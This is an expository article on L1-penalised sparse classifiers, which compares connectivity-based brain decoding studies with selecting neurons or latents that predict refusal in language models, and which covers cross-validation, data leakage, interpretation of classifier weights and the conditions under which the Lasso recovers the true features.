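# L1-penalised feature selection in brain decoding and in neural-network interpretability

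## What a sparse classifier selects, and what counts as a component

L1-penalised feature selection is a statistical method for choosing, from a very large number of measurements (features), a small set that is enough to predict an outcome. A researcher fits a classifier, a formula that turns features into a predicted label, and adds an L1 penalty to the fitting criterion. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the formula's coefficients. It sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the features with non-zero coefficients are the selected set. When the penalty leaves only a few such features, the classifier is called sparse.

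Neuroscientists use the method in brain decoding, which predicts a person's mental state or diagnosis from brain recordings. *Sparse Predictive Structure of Deconvolved Functional Brain Networks* (Furlanello, Cristoforetti and colleagues, 2013) tried to predict whether a volunteer was attending to the left or right half of the visual field from magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic field with sensors around the head. The features were connections between pairs of sensors. The scanner's 274 sensors make 37,401 pairs, and the analysis covered 252 trials, so there were nearly 150 times as many candidate connections as trials. A sparse classifier can reduce these to the few connections that help predict the side on new trials.

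Like brains, large language models have a great many internal parts, and only some of them may matter for a given behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings, would like a short list of the parts that matter. Whether the procedure that shortens a list of brain connections can produce one depends on what the classifier is given as features and on what a researcher may conclude from the features it selects.

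### From a brain or a transformer to a table of features

A classifier needs a table with one row per observation and one column per feature. Brain-network researchers build this table from graphs. Each node is a sensor or brain region, and each edge is a statistical dependence between the signals at two nodes. Neuroscientists call the whole pattern of dependences functional connectivity. Furlanello and colleagues measured each edge by spectral coherence, which is high when two signals keep a steady relation at a given frequency. Each trial gave one network, whose edge values made one row, and the label was +1 or −1 depending on which side the participant attended to. Studies of diagnosis typically use one network per person instead. A strong edge does not imply that a nerve fibre connects the two sites, because their signals can be dependent merely because both follow a third site.

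The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose hidden units are called neurons, transforms each position separately. The values that all these parts take while the model processes a prompt are called activations, and anyone with access to the model can record them all.

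In a brain study, the scanner's sensors at least partly determine the features, but in a transformer the researcher has to choose them. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, count neurons, attention heads, entire layers and circuits as possible components. A circuit is a set of components, and of edges between them, said to carry out a given behaviour. "Edge" now means a path in the model's computation graph along which one component's output actually reaches another. Sparse-autoencoder latents are another candidate. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection, and each direction in the collection is a latent.

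Interpretability researchers turned to sparse-autoencoder latents because the concepts a network computes with may not correspond to individual neurons, but the case for the switch has weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature set as these latents, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. The choice between neurons and latents still affects how many components are selected, since a behaviour that needs a handful of components in one description may need hundreds in another.

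With components in place of connections, the two tables line up like this:

| Part of the table | Brain decoding | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Row | Trial or person | Prompt |
| Column | Edge between two sensors or regions | Component: neuron, attention head, latent or edge |
| Entry | Strength of a dependence, estimated from a noisy recording | Activation, recorded exactly |
| Label | Mental state or diagnosis | Behaviour, such as refusal |

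Brain decoding and neural-network interpretability correspond least closely in their features, the columns of the data matrix, because a numbered neuron in one model has no obvious counterpart in another model, whereas a brain region has a counterpart in another person's brain.

### How the penalty produces exact zeros

The standard sparse classifier is logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Let there be N observations and p features, let xᵢⱼ be the value of feature j in observation i, and let the label yᵢ be 1 or 0 (refuses or complies, say). The classifier computes a score ηᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−ηᵢ)), that the label is 1. The fit then chooses the intercept β₀ and the coefficients βⱼ that minimise

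(1/N) Σᵢ [log(1 + exp(ηᵢ)) − yᵢηᵢ] + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|.

The first part is small when the classifier gives high probability to the labels that occurred. The second part is the L1 penalty, and λ ≥ 0 sets its strength. The intercept is not penalised. Researchers usually rescale all features to the same variance first, because a feature with large raw values needs only a small coefficient and would otherwise escape most of the penalty. This matters in a transformer, where activations can differ widely in scale.

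The Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, gives the simplest example of how this penalty sets coefficients to exactly zero. Suppose there is one feature, with variance 1, and ordinary least squares would give it the coefficient z. The Lasso then minimises ½(z − β)² + λ|β|. The solution, called soft thresholding, moves z towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. Ridge regression, which penalises the square of the coefficient, minimises ½(z − β)² + ½λβ² and has the solution z/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.5, a strong feature with z = 2 gets 1.5 from the Lasso and about 1.33 from ridge. A weak feature with z = 0.3 gets exactly 0 from the Lasso and 0.2 from ridge.

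The two penalties differ in how they treat a small step away from zero. Raising the weak feature's coefficient from 0 to 0.1 reduces the misfit ½(0.3 − β)² from 0.045 to 0.020, a reduction of 0.025. The L1 penalty on that step is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, twice the reduction, while the squared penalty is only 0.0025. As the step gets smaller, the squared penalty shrinks faster than the reduction in misfit, so ridge regression always moves the coefficient away from 0, however weak the feature. The L1 penalty shrinks in proportion to the step and remains larger than the reduction, so the coefficient stays at 0.

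Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, apply the same rule to many features, one coefficient at a time. For each feature, they compute what the other features leave unexplained, fit the feature to that remainder and soft-threshold the result. They cycle through the features until the coefficients stop changing. For logistic regression, they add an outer loop that replaces the criterion with a quadratic approximation around the current estimates. A feature's coefficient is therefore zero when the feature adds too little to what the others already predict, even if it is strongly related to the label on its own.

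Near-duplicate features bring this out. Given two identical columns, ridge regression splits the weight equally between them. The Lasso has no reason to prefer one to the other or any division between them, and with two highly correlated columns it tends to keep one and discard the other, which makes its selections unstable. The elastic net is a compromise with the penalty

λ Σⱼ [α|βⱼ| + ½(1 − α)βⱼ²],

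where α runs from 0 (ridge) to 1 (Lasso). Its one-coefficient solution soft-thresholds z by λα and then divides by 1 + λ(1 − α), so it still produces exact zeros, but the squared term pulls the coefficients of correlated features towards each other and tends to keep or drop them as a group.

Friedman and colleagues compare the three penalties on a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 3,571 genes. Ridge regression gives every gene a non-zero coefficient. The Lasso can select at most 72 genes, the number of patients, however many are relevant to the disease. Likewise, a Lasso fitted to 252 trials could select at most 252 of 37,401 brain connections, and one fitted to 500 prompts could select at most 500 of a million latents. A short list of selected features is therefore weak evidence that few are involved, because a small dataset guarantees a short list.

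### Choosing the penalty strength and measuring accuracy

The penalty strength λ determines how many features the classifier keeps, but the criterion does not set λ. When λ is high enough, every coefficient is zero, and features enter the model as λ falls. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, fit the classifier on nine for a range of λ values, measure the error on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set. The obvious choice is the λ with the lowest average error. The software package glmnet also offers a stricter choice, the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of that minimum. In an example from its guide, with 20 features, the minimum is at λ = 0.076 and keeps nine features, while the stricter rule gives λ = 0.145 and keeps eight. The two models include different sets of features, although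 their errors are too close to distinguish them by accuracy with data of this kind.

The cross-validation accuracy used to choose λ is not a fair estimate of performance, because the chosen value scored best partly by suiting those particular test sets. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard remedy, nested cross-validation. An outer loop sets some data aside, an inner loop splits the rest again to choose λ, and the classifier is then tested once on the data set aside. The paper reports that the uncertainty is still large, with typical confidence intervals of 10% in neuroimaging. It also advises against the popular practice of leaving out one observation at a time, because this gives unstable estimates.

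The held-out data must also be independent of the rest. Brain signals recorded a few seconds apart resemble each other, so Varoquaux and colleagues recommend leaving out whole sessions or subjects. Prompts written from one template also resemble each other, so a language-model study should keep them on the same side of the split. Otherwise the classifier can score well by recognising the template.

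In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) measured how much it matters if test participants' data are used to select features. They predicted traits of young people from brain connectivity, using only the most promising 5% of connections. When they selected the connections using the training participants alone, the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems was 0.01, which is chance level. When they included the test participants in the selection, it rose to 0.48. Among thousands of connections, some will correlate with attention problems by chance in any given sample, and selecting them using the test participants lets those chance correlations raise the test score. The correlation for age, which the connections predict well without leakage (0.80), rose by only 0.03. Leakage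 also changed the coefficients used to explain the predictions, which correlated with those from the sound analysis at only 0.39 to 0.72 across datasets and traits.

### Prediction, localisation and causal effect

Suppose a sparse classifier, properly fitted to a language model's activations, keeps 20 neurons and predicts refusal accurately on new prompts. A reader might take this result to show any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that these neurons predict refusal, that refusal is localised in them (they carry it and the other neurons do not), or that changing them would change whether the model refuses.

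If the goal is prediction, accuracy on held-out data is enough. A single neuron's contribution is then its out-of-sample relevance, the amount it adds to predictions on that data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its running example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

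A sparse fit can fail to localise a behaviour in two ways. It can leave out neurons that carry information about the behaviour, since a near-duplicate of a selected neuron may get a coefficient of zero. It can also include neurons that carry no such information. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give a two-channel example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, so both channels get weights of equal size even though channel 2 contains none of the signal. In a language model, a neuron that tracks prompt length could be selected in the same way, by cancelling the effect of length on another neuron.

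Sparsity does not solve this problem. In simulations with 64 channels and a known source, Haufe and colleagues found that the weights of an L1-penalised logistic regression correlated with the true pattern at 0.65, compared with 0.76 for the squared penalty. They also derived a correction for linear classifiers, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. Up to scale, this gives the covariance of each feature with the classifier's output. In the heartbeat example, channel 2 then gets zero, as it should. In the simulations, the corrected patterns correlated with the true ones at 0.96 to 0.99. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the same correction to classifier weights on brain connections. The correction can turn a short list of features into a long one, because sparse weights can extract a signal that is present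 in many features, and the corrected pattern is then non-zero for all of them.

A direct check on localisation is to remove the selected neurons from the classifier's inputs and fit it again. If accuracy hardly drops, the other neurons carry the information too. Comparing the selected set with random sets of the same size also helps, since random sets may predict surprisingly well in a large network.

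A causal claim requires an intervention, which is far easier to make in a transformer than in a brain. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut, and who may therefore remove the wrong tissue. An interpretability researcher can undo the cut. The usual method is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a component's output with zero, its average or its value on another input, then runs the prompt again to see what changes. If ablating the 20 neurons lowers the refusal rate, they affect refusal, at least on those prompts and for that kind of replacement. Joshi and colleagues call such a result "not yet a unique localisation", since ablating a different set might have the same effect.

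The interpretation of a selected set also depends on whether the label describes the input or the response. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives separate rules for stimulus-based and response-based experiments, and extends them to any encoding or decoding model trained on experimental data. The same distinction applies to prompts. A classifier can learn to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, which describes the input, or refusals from compliance, which describes the model's behaviour. The two labels will mostly agree in a well-behaved model, so a set selected with one can easily be mistaken for an explanation of the other. Telling them apart requires prompts on which the labels disagree, such as harmful requests that the model grants.

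Even a successful ablation does not establish what a component does. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that an attention head should not be labelled "the head that does X" without matched interventions to test that role, even if the head matters for the behaviour, a classifier can decode the relevant information from it, and the effects of ablating it are reversible. A sparse classifier fitted to recorded activations shows only that the information can be decoded.

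## Brain-decoding experiments: selecting connections that predict

Neuroscientists can seldom ablate a connection in a human brain, so their main evidence for a selected set of connections is that it predicts new data. The attention study by Furlanello and colleagues shows each step from a raw recording to such a set. Its data came from a public decoding competition in 2010. Four volunteers kept their eyes on a cross in the centre of a screen while a cue told them which side to attend to for the next 2.5 seconds. Furlanello and colleagues analysed only the first volunteer's data, with 126 trials for each side. Many groups had already tried methods on this dataset, and some had badly overestimated their accuracy because of selection bias.

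### From recordings to a predictive network

The researchers computed a coherence network for each trial in each 2 Hz frequency bin from 5 to 40 Hz. Each network had 37,401 edges.

Many of these edges are probably indirect. *Highly sensitive inference of time-delayed gene regulation by network deconvolution* gives a simple example from genetics: if gene A regulates gene B and B regulates gene C, then A and C can be strongly correlated although neither acts on the other. Network deconvolution is a method for removing such links. It assumes that effects are linear and multiply along a path. Let the matrix D hold the direct strengths between nodes. Paths of two steps then contribute D², paths of three steps contribute D³, and the observed matrix T is the sum over paths of every length:

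T = D + D² + D³ + … = D(I − D)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. *Combining Mendelian randomization and network deconvolution for inference of causal networks* gives this derivation, with the condition that every eigenvalue of D must be smaller than 1 in absolute value, since otherwise the sum does not converge. Solving for the direct strengths gives D = T(I + T)⁻¹. The two matrices have the same eigenvectors, so the solution only changes the eigenvalues: each eigenvalue λ of the observed matrix becomes λ/(λ + 1). (Here λ is an eigenvalue and has nothing to do with the penalty strength.)

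Suppose A–B and B–C each have a direct strength of 0.5 and A–C has none. Adding up all paths, including those that double back, gives observed strengths of 1 for A–B, 1 for B–C and 0.5 for A–C. The eigenvalue map recovers the direct strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 exactly.

It does so only if the observed matrix is on the right scale, and nobody knows the right scale for a coherence network. Furlanello and colleagues rescaled each network so that its eigenvalues lay between −1 and 1. With the example matrix shrunk until its largest eigenvalue is 1, the map gives 0.25 for the two direct edges and 0.07 for A–C. The false edge is now weaker relative to the true ones but remains. Other scales can do more harm. *Graph reconstruction using covariance-based methods* shows that, for a chain of four nodes, some values of the scaling parameter set a direct edge to zero while the indirect edges remain.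 Deconvolution also removes only paths through recorded nodes, whereas two neighbouring MEG sensors can pick up the same brain source.

The next step is the sparse fit. Let yᵢ be the label of trial i (+1 or −1) and xᵢⱼ the deconvolved strength of edge j in that trial. The elastic net minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + τ Σⱼ |βⱼ| + μ Σⱼ βⱼ².

Furlanello and colleagues fitted the labels with linear rather than logistic regression. They chose the elastic net because the Lasso is unstable when features are correlated. They kept μ small and constant and tuned τ, which controls how many edges the model keeps.

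The researchers used the elastic net to select edges, then fitted a ridge regression on only those edges to set their weights. The second fit was meant to undo most of the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes in the coefficients it keeps.

They repeated the whole fit on ten random splits of the data, each with 168 trials for development and 84 for testing, and tuned the penalties by four-fold cross-validation within the development trials. The best frequencies were in the alpha band (8–13 Hz), as earlier work on the dataset had found, and all the reported comparisons use networks at 11 Hz. They probably chose this frequency using development sets that together contained almost every trial, including those used for testing in other splits. The resulting bias should be small, because there were fewer than twenty frequencies to choose from and the alpha band was the expected result.

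Finally, the researchers averaged each edge's coefficient over the ten splits and took the absolute value. They call the result a sparse deconvolved predictive network. Averaging hides how consistently the splits selected an edge. An edge with a coefficient of 1 in one split and 0 in the other nine gets the same final weight as an edge with a coefficient of 0.1 in all ten. An edge whose coefficient changes sign between splits can end up with a weight near zero. The averaged network also contains every edge that any split selected, unless its coefficients cancel exactly, so it is less sparse than the individual models.

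### What the accuracies support

Furlanello and colleagues compared the elastic net with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and with three versions of the support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. The table gives the average accuracy on the test trials, with standard errors in brackets.

| Classifier | Original networks | Deconvolved networks |
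|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.71 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.03) |
| Random forest | 0.71 (0.01) | 0.70 (0.02) |
| SVM, linear | 0.65 (0.02) | 0.72 (0.02) |
| SVM, Hamming distance | 0.67 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.03) |
| SVM, distance between whole graphs | 0.56 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.05) |

The elastic net's accuracy was 0.03 higher with deconvolution, or two or three more correct predictions in a test set of 84 trials. If the two accuracies were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.04, which is larger than the gain. Comparing the accuracies split by split might be more sensitive, but the paper does not report this. The standard errors are probably also too small, because the ten test sets reuse the same 252 trials. The linear SVM's gain of 0.07 is harder to attribute to chance.

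An earlier study reached 0.67 by applying the elastic net to summary statistics of the sensor signals, without any network. It reached 0.73 when it described the signals by a discrete cosine transform, which breaks them down into smooth waves. The 0.74 reached with coherence networks is well above the first result but only slightly above the second, so these networks are not clearly better for this task than a good description of the individual signals.

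The SVM with the Hamming distance had every edge available and also scored 0.74, so the best accuracy did not require sparsity. Selection seems to have helped more before deconvolution, when the two methods with built-in feature selection (the elastic net and the random forest) both scored 0.71, while the linear and Hamming SVMs scored 0.65 and 0.67.

None of these accuracies measures the relevance of an individual edge. The abstract describes the edge weights as "defined by their relevance for out of sample predictions", but the weights are coefficients estimated from the development trials. Accuracy on the test trials shows how well all the selected edges predict together. The whole model could reach 0.74 even if an edge had a large weight because it cancels noise in another edge, or because it happened to fit the development trials. To measure one edge's out-of-sample relevance, a researcher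 could shuffle its values among the test trials and record how far accuracy falls. With 84 test trials, however, a single changed prediction moves accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, so the effect of most individual edges would be too small to distinguish from noise. Furlanello and colleagues did not run such a test, and they do not report how many edges the elastic net selected or which ones.

### Penalties that use the structure of the network

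An ordinary L1 penalty does not account for which edges share nodes or where those nodes are in the brain. Several groups have built this information into the penalty, hoping to make the selections more accurate or easier to interpret.

Arroyo-Relión, Kessler and colleagues (2017), in *Network Classification with Applications to Brain Connectomics*, wanted a classifier that uses few brain regions as well as few edges. They arrange the coefficients in a symmetric matrix B, where Bᵢⱼ belongs to the edge between regions i and j, and add the penalty

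λ (Σᵢ ‖Bᵢ‖ + ρ Σᵢⱼ |Bᵢⱼ|).

Here ‖Bᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients of all edges at region i. It has a sharp corner at zero, like the absolute value of a single coefficient, so the penalty can remove all of a region's edges at once. Each edge belongs to two regions and is kept only if both regions are kept. Because the groups overlap, the first term alone usually produces no zeros, and the L1 term is needed to produce them.

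They tested the method on functional MRI (fMRI) scans, which track blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, from two studies of schizophrenia. The public COBRE dataset had 54 patients and 70 controls, and a dataset from the University of Michigan had 39 and 40. A division of the brain into 264 regions gave about 34,700 edges per person. Nested ten-fold cross-validation produced these accuracies, in per cent, with standard errors in brackets:

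| Classifier | COBRE | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 80.1 (5.6) | 60.9 (5.6) |
| Elastic net | 89.5 (1.8) | 82.6 (4.7) |
| SVM with L1 penalty | 87.9 (2.2) | 86.2 (4.3) |
| Node-and-edge penalty | 92.7 (2.6) | 85.9 (3.6) |
| SVM without selection | 93.5 (2.1) | 89.8 (2.5) |

The Lasso did worst on both datasets, which supports Furlanello and colleagues' decision to avoid it. The node-and-edge penalty did better than the elastic net, but by little more than one standard error, and the SVM that used every edge did best. In these data, then, selecting edges was worthwhile only if it made the result easier to interpret.

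However, the number of selected edges is hard to interpret. The most accurate node-and-edge model used 1,886 edges (5.4%) on the COBRE data and 29,733 edges (85.6%) on the Michigan data. Arroyo-Relión and colleagues then took the sparsest model whose accuracy was within one standard error of the best, which had 549 edges on COBRE and 11,748 on Michigan, a twentyfold difference for the same disease and method. Even the model with 549 edges involved 217 regions, over four fifths of the total. The Michigan scans came from five experiments over seven years and were noisier, so the number of selected edges may depend on the quality of the data as much as on the disease.

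In the same study, a classifier trained on the COBRE data was 73.5% accurate on the Michigan data, and one trained on the Michigan data was 78.3% accurate on the COBRE data, in both cases after the researchers adjusted the intercept to the new dataset. Some of what the classifiers learned therefore carries over. But the lists of the 15 edges selected most often from each dataset under repeated resampling had no edge in common. Both lists did tend to include edges involving the default mode network, a group of regions that many studies have linked to schizophrenia and other psychiatric disorders.

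Watanabe, Kessler and colleagues (2013), in *Disease Prediction based on Functional Connectomes*, used the positions of the regions instead. Their assumption is that psychiatric disorders affect contiguous patches of brain, so that if a disorder alters one connection, it probably alters the connections next to it. They placed 347 regions on a regular grid, which gives 60,031 edges. Two edges are neighbours if they share one end and their other ends are one grid step apart. The penalty, called the fused Lasso, is

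λ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + γ Σ |wⱼ − wₖ|,

where wⱼ is the weight of edge j and the second sum runs over pairs of neighbouring edges. It favours patches of edges with equal weights. A variant called GraphNet squares the differences, which gives patches with smoother boundaries.

No one knows which connections a disease alters, so the researchers first ran a simulation in which they chose the altered connections themselves. They generated networks with 2,145 connections and, in the simulated patients, strengthened the 25 connections between two clusters of five regions each by 0.6 standard deviations. After training on 50 patients and 50 controls, the Lasso and the elastic net were each 77.0% accurate on new cases, GraphNet 85.6% and the fused Lasso 88.2%.

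The researchers also scored how well each method's weights picked out the altered edges. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen altered edge has a larger absolute weight than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Lasso scored 0.921, the elastic net 0.939, GraphNet 0.997 and the fused Lasso 0.998. A method can rank edges well and still select mostly false positives. The Lasso selected 230 edges and the fused Lasso 92, but at most 25 in either set could be correct.

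The simulation favoured the spatial penalties because the altered edges formed a patch, as Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge. They also generated each edge independently, which made the simulation easier than real data because it lacked the correlations between edges that make the Lasso unstable. The spatial penalties' advantage shrank as the training set grew. With 200 training cases, the Lasso reached 85.8% and the fused Lasso 90.6%.

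On real scans of 54 people with schizophrenia and 67 controls, the advantage in accuracy disappeared. With about 3,000 edges selected, the elastic net was 73.5% accurate, the fused Lasso 71.9% and GraphNet 70.3%, and all three became more accurate as more edges were selected. The fused Lasso selected edges in neat clusters, while the elastic net's were scattered, and Watanabe and colleagues consider the clusters easier to interpret biologically. But the penalty favours clusters, so finding them is not evidence that the disease affects clusters of connections. Showing that would require better prediction or agreement between independent samples.

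Agreement between samples can itself be part of the fitting criterion. Rosa, Portugal and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse network-based models for patient classification using fMRI*, chose the penalty strength of an L1-penalised SVM by accuracy and stability together. For two training sets that lead to selected sets I and I′, their measure of overlap is

(|I ∩ I′| − E) / max(|I|, |I′|),

where E is the number of edges that two random sets of the same sizes would share on average. Stability is the average overlap over all pairs of training sets. They then chose the penalty strength that minimised (1 − accuracy)² + (1 − stability)².

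Rosa and colleagues applied this to two fMRI studies of depression in which participants looked at emotional faces. One had 19 patients and 19 controls, and the other had 30 of each. The brain atlas gave 9,316 edges, which they estimated with the graphical Lasso, a method that puts an L1 penalty on the inverse of the covariance matrix. Under a Gaussian model, a zero in this inverse means that two regions are independent given the signals of all other regions, so the method serves the same purpose as deconvolution. The classifier was 79% accurate in the smaller study and 85% in the larger. When the inverse covariance was estimated without a penalty, accuracy was only 29% and 50%, no better than chance. Inverting a noisy covariance matrix exactly can apparently reduce accuracy more than the indirect links it is meant to remove.

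Sparsity did not cost accuracy here. An SVM with a squared penalty, which keeps all edges, reached 74% and 78%. It was also less stable, at 38% and 26%, against 54% and 57% for the L1 penalty. (For this comparison, the researchers set the smallest weights of the dense SVM to zero.)

The smaller study's stability of 54% is low given how much the training sets behind it overlapped. Each set had 34 people, and any two sets shared 32 of them. Replacing two people was therefore enough to change almost half of the selected edges, even though the researchers had tuned the classifier for stability.

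Fitted to all participants, the classifier selected 62 edges in the smaller study and 45 in the larger. Rosa and colleagues tested each weight against fits with shuffled diagnoses and corrected for the number of tests, because thousands of uncorrected tests would produce false positives. This left 59 and 38 edges. No edge appears in both lists, and two random lists of these lengths would share only 0.24 edges on average, so the overlap in single edges is no better than chance. The smaller study's patients were unmedicated, while the larger study included people with bipolar disorder and people on various medications. Participants judged the gender of faces in the smaller study and simply watched in the larger. Rosa and colleagues therefore expected somewhat different edges, and they note that both lists feature connections between the cortex and deeper regions involved in emotion. They also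 warn that each prediction depends on all the selected edges, including those not expected from any theory of depression.

### Whether the discarded connections predict too

Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024) observe in *Choosing explanation over performance* that most studies predicting cognitive ability from brain data achieve statistical significance but give little insight into the biology. One possible reason is that many other sets of connections would have predicted as well as the selected one. The direct test is to build a classifier from the discarded connections.

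Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers*, used data from 12,200 participants in four datasets to predict 13 outcomes, including age, sex, cognitive abilities and psychiatric symptoms. A common method correlates each connection, or edge, with the outcome in the training data, keeps the most strongly correlated edges and discards the rest. They instead kept all the edges, divided them by rank into ten groups of about 3,600, and trained a separate model on each group, so that no two models shared an edge.

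The lower groups often predicted about as well as the top one. For executive function (abilities such as attention and working memory) in a Philadelphia dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.33 for the top group, 0.32 for the second and 0.31 for the sixth. When Adkinson and colleagues tested the Philadelphia models on participants from another study, the correlations were again similar, at 0.14 for the top group and 0.13 for the ninth. But the models differed in which parts of the brain were important. For instance, connections between visual association areas and the frontoparietal network were prominent in the top group's model but mattered less in the next four. On average, the pattern of brain networks in one group's model explained only 13% of the variance in another's.

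These predictions are weak, which makes it easier for different sets of connections to perform equally well. A correlation of 0.14 accounts for 2% of the variation between people. Many of the models, including some built on the top group, had larger squared errors than guessing the average score for everyone would, although they could still rank people better than chance. The tests that found no significant difference between the top group and the second, fifth or sixth also had little statistical power. Each used six pairs of models, too few to establish that the groups predict equally well.

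How well the lower groups predict also depends on the method. When Adkinson and colleagues used ridge regression within each group, accuracy fell steadily from the top group downwards, although groups below the top still predicted significantly. Accuracy also fell faster when they measured edges by partial correlation, which removes the influence of other regions, and when they used anatomical connections traced by diffusion imaging. So ordinary correlations between regions seem to make the discarded edges look more useful than they are, because part of the same signal appears in many edges. Adkinson and colleagues also raised the possibility that the discarded edges pick up confounds such as head movement in the scanner, but lower groups still predicted after they controlled for movement, age, sex, ethnicity and socio-economic status.

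*Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis* (2025) measures how redundant the edges are within each person's connectivity matrix, where each row lists one region's connections to all the others. The matrix's effective rank, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe its rows, was only 7% to 38% of the number of columns, depending on the dataset. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because a classifier compares different people, not the edges within one person's network.

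Adding discarded edges back to a model often does not improve its predictions, even when those edges can predict on their own. In Adkinson and colleagues' data, ridge regression did worse on all the edges than on the top group alone. *Explainable Deep Learning of Resting-State Functional Connectomes Reveals Network Biomarkers* (2026) found the same with a neural network that predicts adolescents' intelligence scores. Its selection procedure keeps the edges that are chosen consistently across resampled versions of the data. Without selection, the share of variance explained fell from 0.336 to 0.313 for one score and from 0.312 to 0.293 for another. The discarded edges can make a model worse because they add noise while carrying much the same information as the selected ones. Selection can therefore improve prediction even when the selected edges are no more important to the brain than the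 others.

Adkinson and colleagues ranked edges one at a time, so their results do not transfer directly to an L1 penalty. Such ranking tends to put near-duplicate edges in the same group, since they correlate equally well with the outcome. The Lasso tends to keep some near-duplicates and discard others, which should leave more predictive information among the discarded edges than ranking does. The elastic net should fall between the two.

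The amount of redundancy also depends on the choice of features. In *Beyond variance*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for combinations of edges rather than single edges, using fMRI scans of more than 1,000 people doing memory and language tasks. They fitted a statistical model of activity in 100 regions, with one parameter for each region's excitability and one for the coupling between each pair of regions. They then calculated which coordinated changes in these 5,050 parameters would most alter the model's activity. Differences in task performance were concentrated in a small number of these high-impact combinations, while much of the variation between people lay in combinations that hardly affected the model. Networks built from the high-impact combinations predicted performance better than models based on single edges and changed less when the researchers resampled the participants.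 However, the study calculated impact on a fitted model, not on a brain. The researchers also estimated the reference model from all participants, including those whose performance they later predicted, although this step did not use the performance scores.

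## When theory says a sparse fit finds the right features

Nobody knows which connections a sparse fit to brain data should select, so the experiments could only measure prediction and agreement between samples. Statistical theory instead assumes that the outcome is y = Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ + ε, where ε is independent noise and most of the true coefficients βⱼ are exactly zero. The features with non-zero βⱼ form the true set, and the rest are false features. The theorems give conditions under which the Lasso selects exactly the true set.

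### Conditions for recovering the true set

Zhao and Yu (2006) proved in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* that, under several conditions, the Lasso finds the true set of features with probability approaching 1 as the number of observations n grows. The true set must be small compared with n. Its smallest coefficient must be large enough to stand out from estimation noise, which shrinks like 1/√n. The true features must not be nearly redundant with each other, and they must not predict any false feature too well. The number of candidate features matters much less. It can grow like exp(nᶜ) for some c below 1 if the noise is Gaussian, but must grow more slowly if extreme noise values are more frequent.

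The limit on how well the true features may predict a false one is called the irrepresentable condition. Give every feature variance 1. Let C₁₁ be the matrix of correlations among the true features, let C₂₁ hold the correlations of each false feature (one per row) with each true feature, and let sign(β₁) list the signs of the true coefficients as +1 or −1. The condition is

|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

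for every entry, that is, for every false feature. Each row of C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹ contains the coefficients from a regression of one false feature on all the true ones. To check a false feature, run that regression, reverse the sign of each coefficient that belongs to a true feature with a negative βⱼ, and add them up. The total must lie between −1 and 1. Zhao and Yu showed that, when the number of features is fixed, recovery is impossible to guarantee without this condition. A slightly stronger version, which keeps every total at least some fixed distance η from the limits, is sufficient.

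Their simplest example has three features. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent with variance 1, and let

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e,

where e is independent noise with variance 1, so that x₃ also has variance 1. The outcome depends only on x₁ and x₂. Since these are uncorrelated, C₁₁ is the identity matrix, and the total for x₃ is ⅔ sign(β₁) + ⅔ sign(β₂). With true coefficients of −2 and 3, the total is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0 and the condition holds. With 2 and 3, it is 4/3 and the condition fails.

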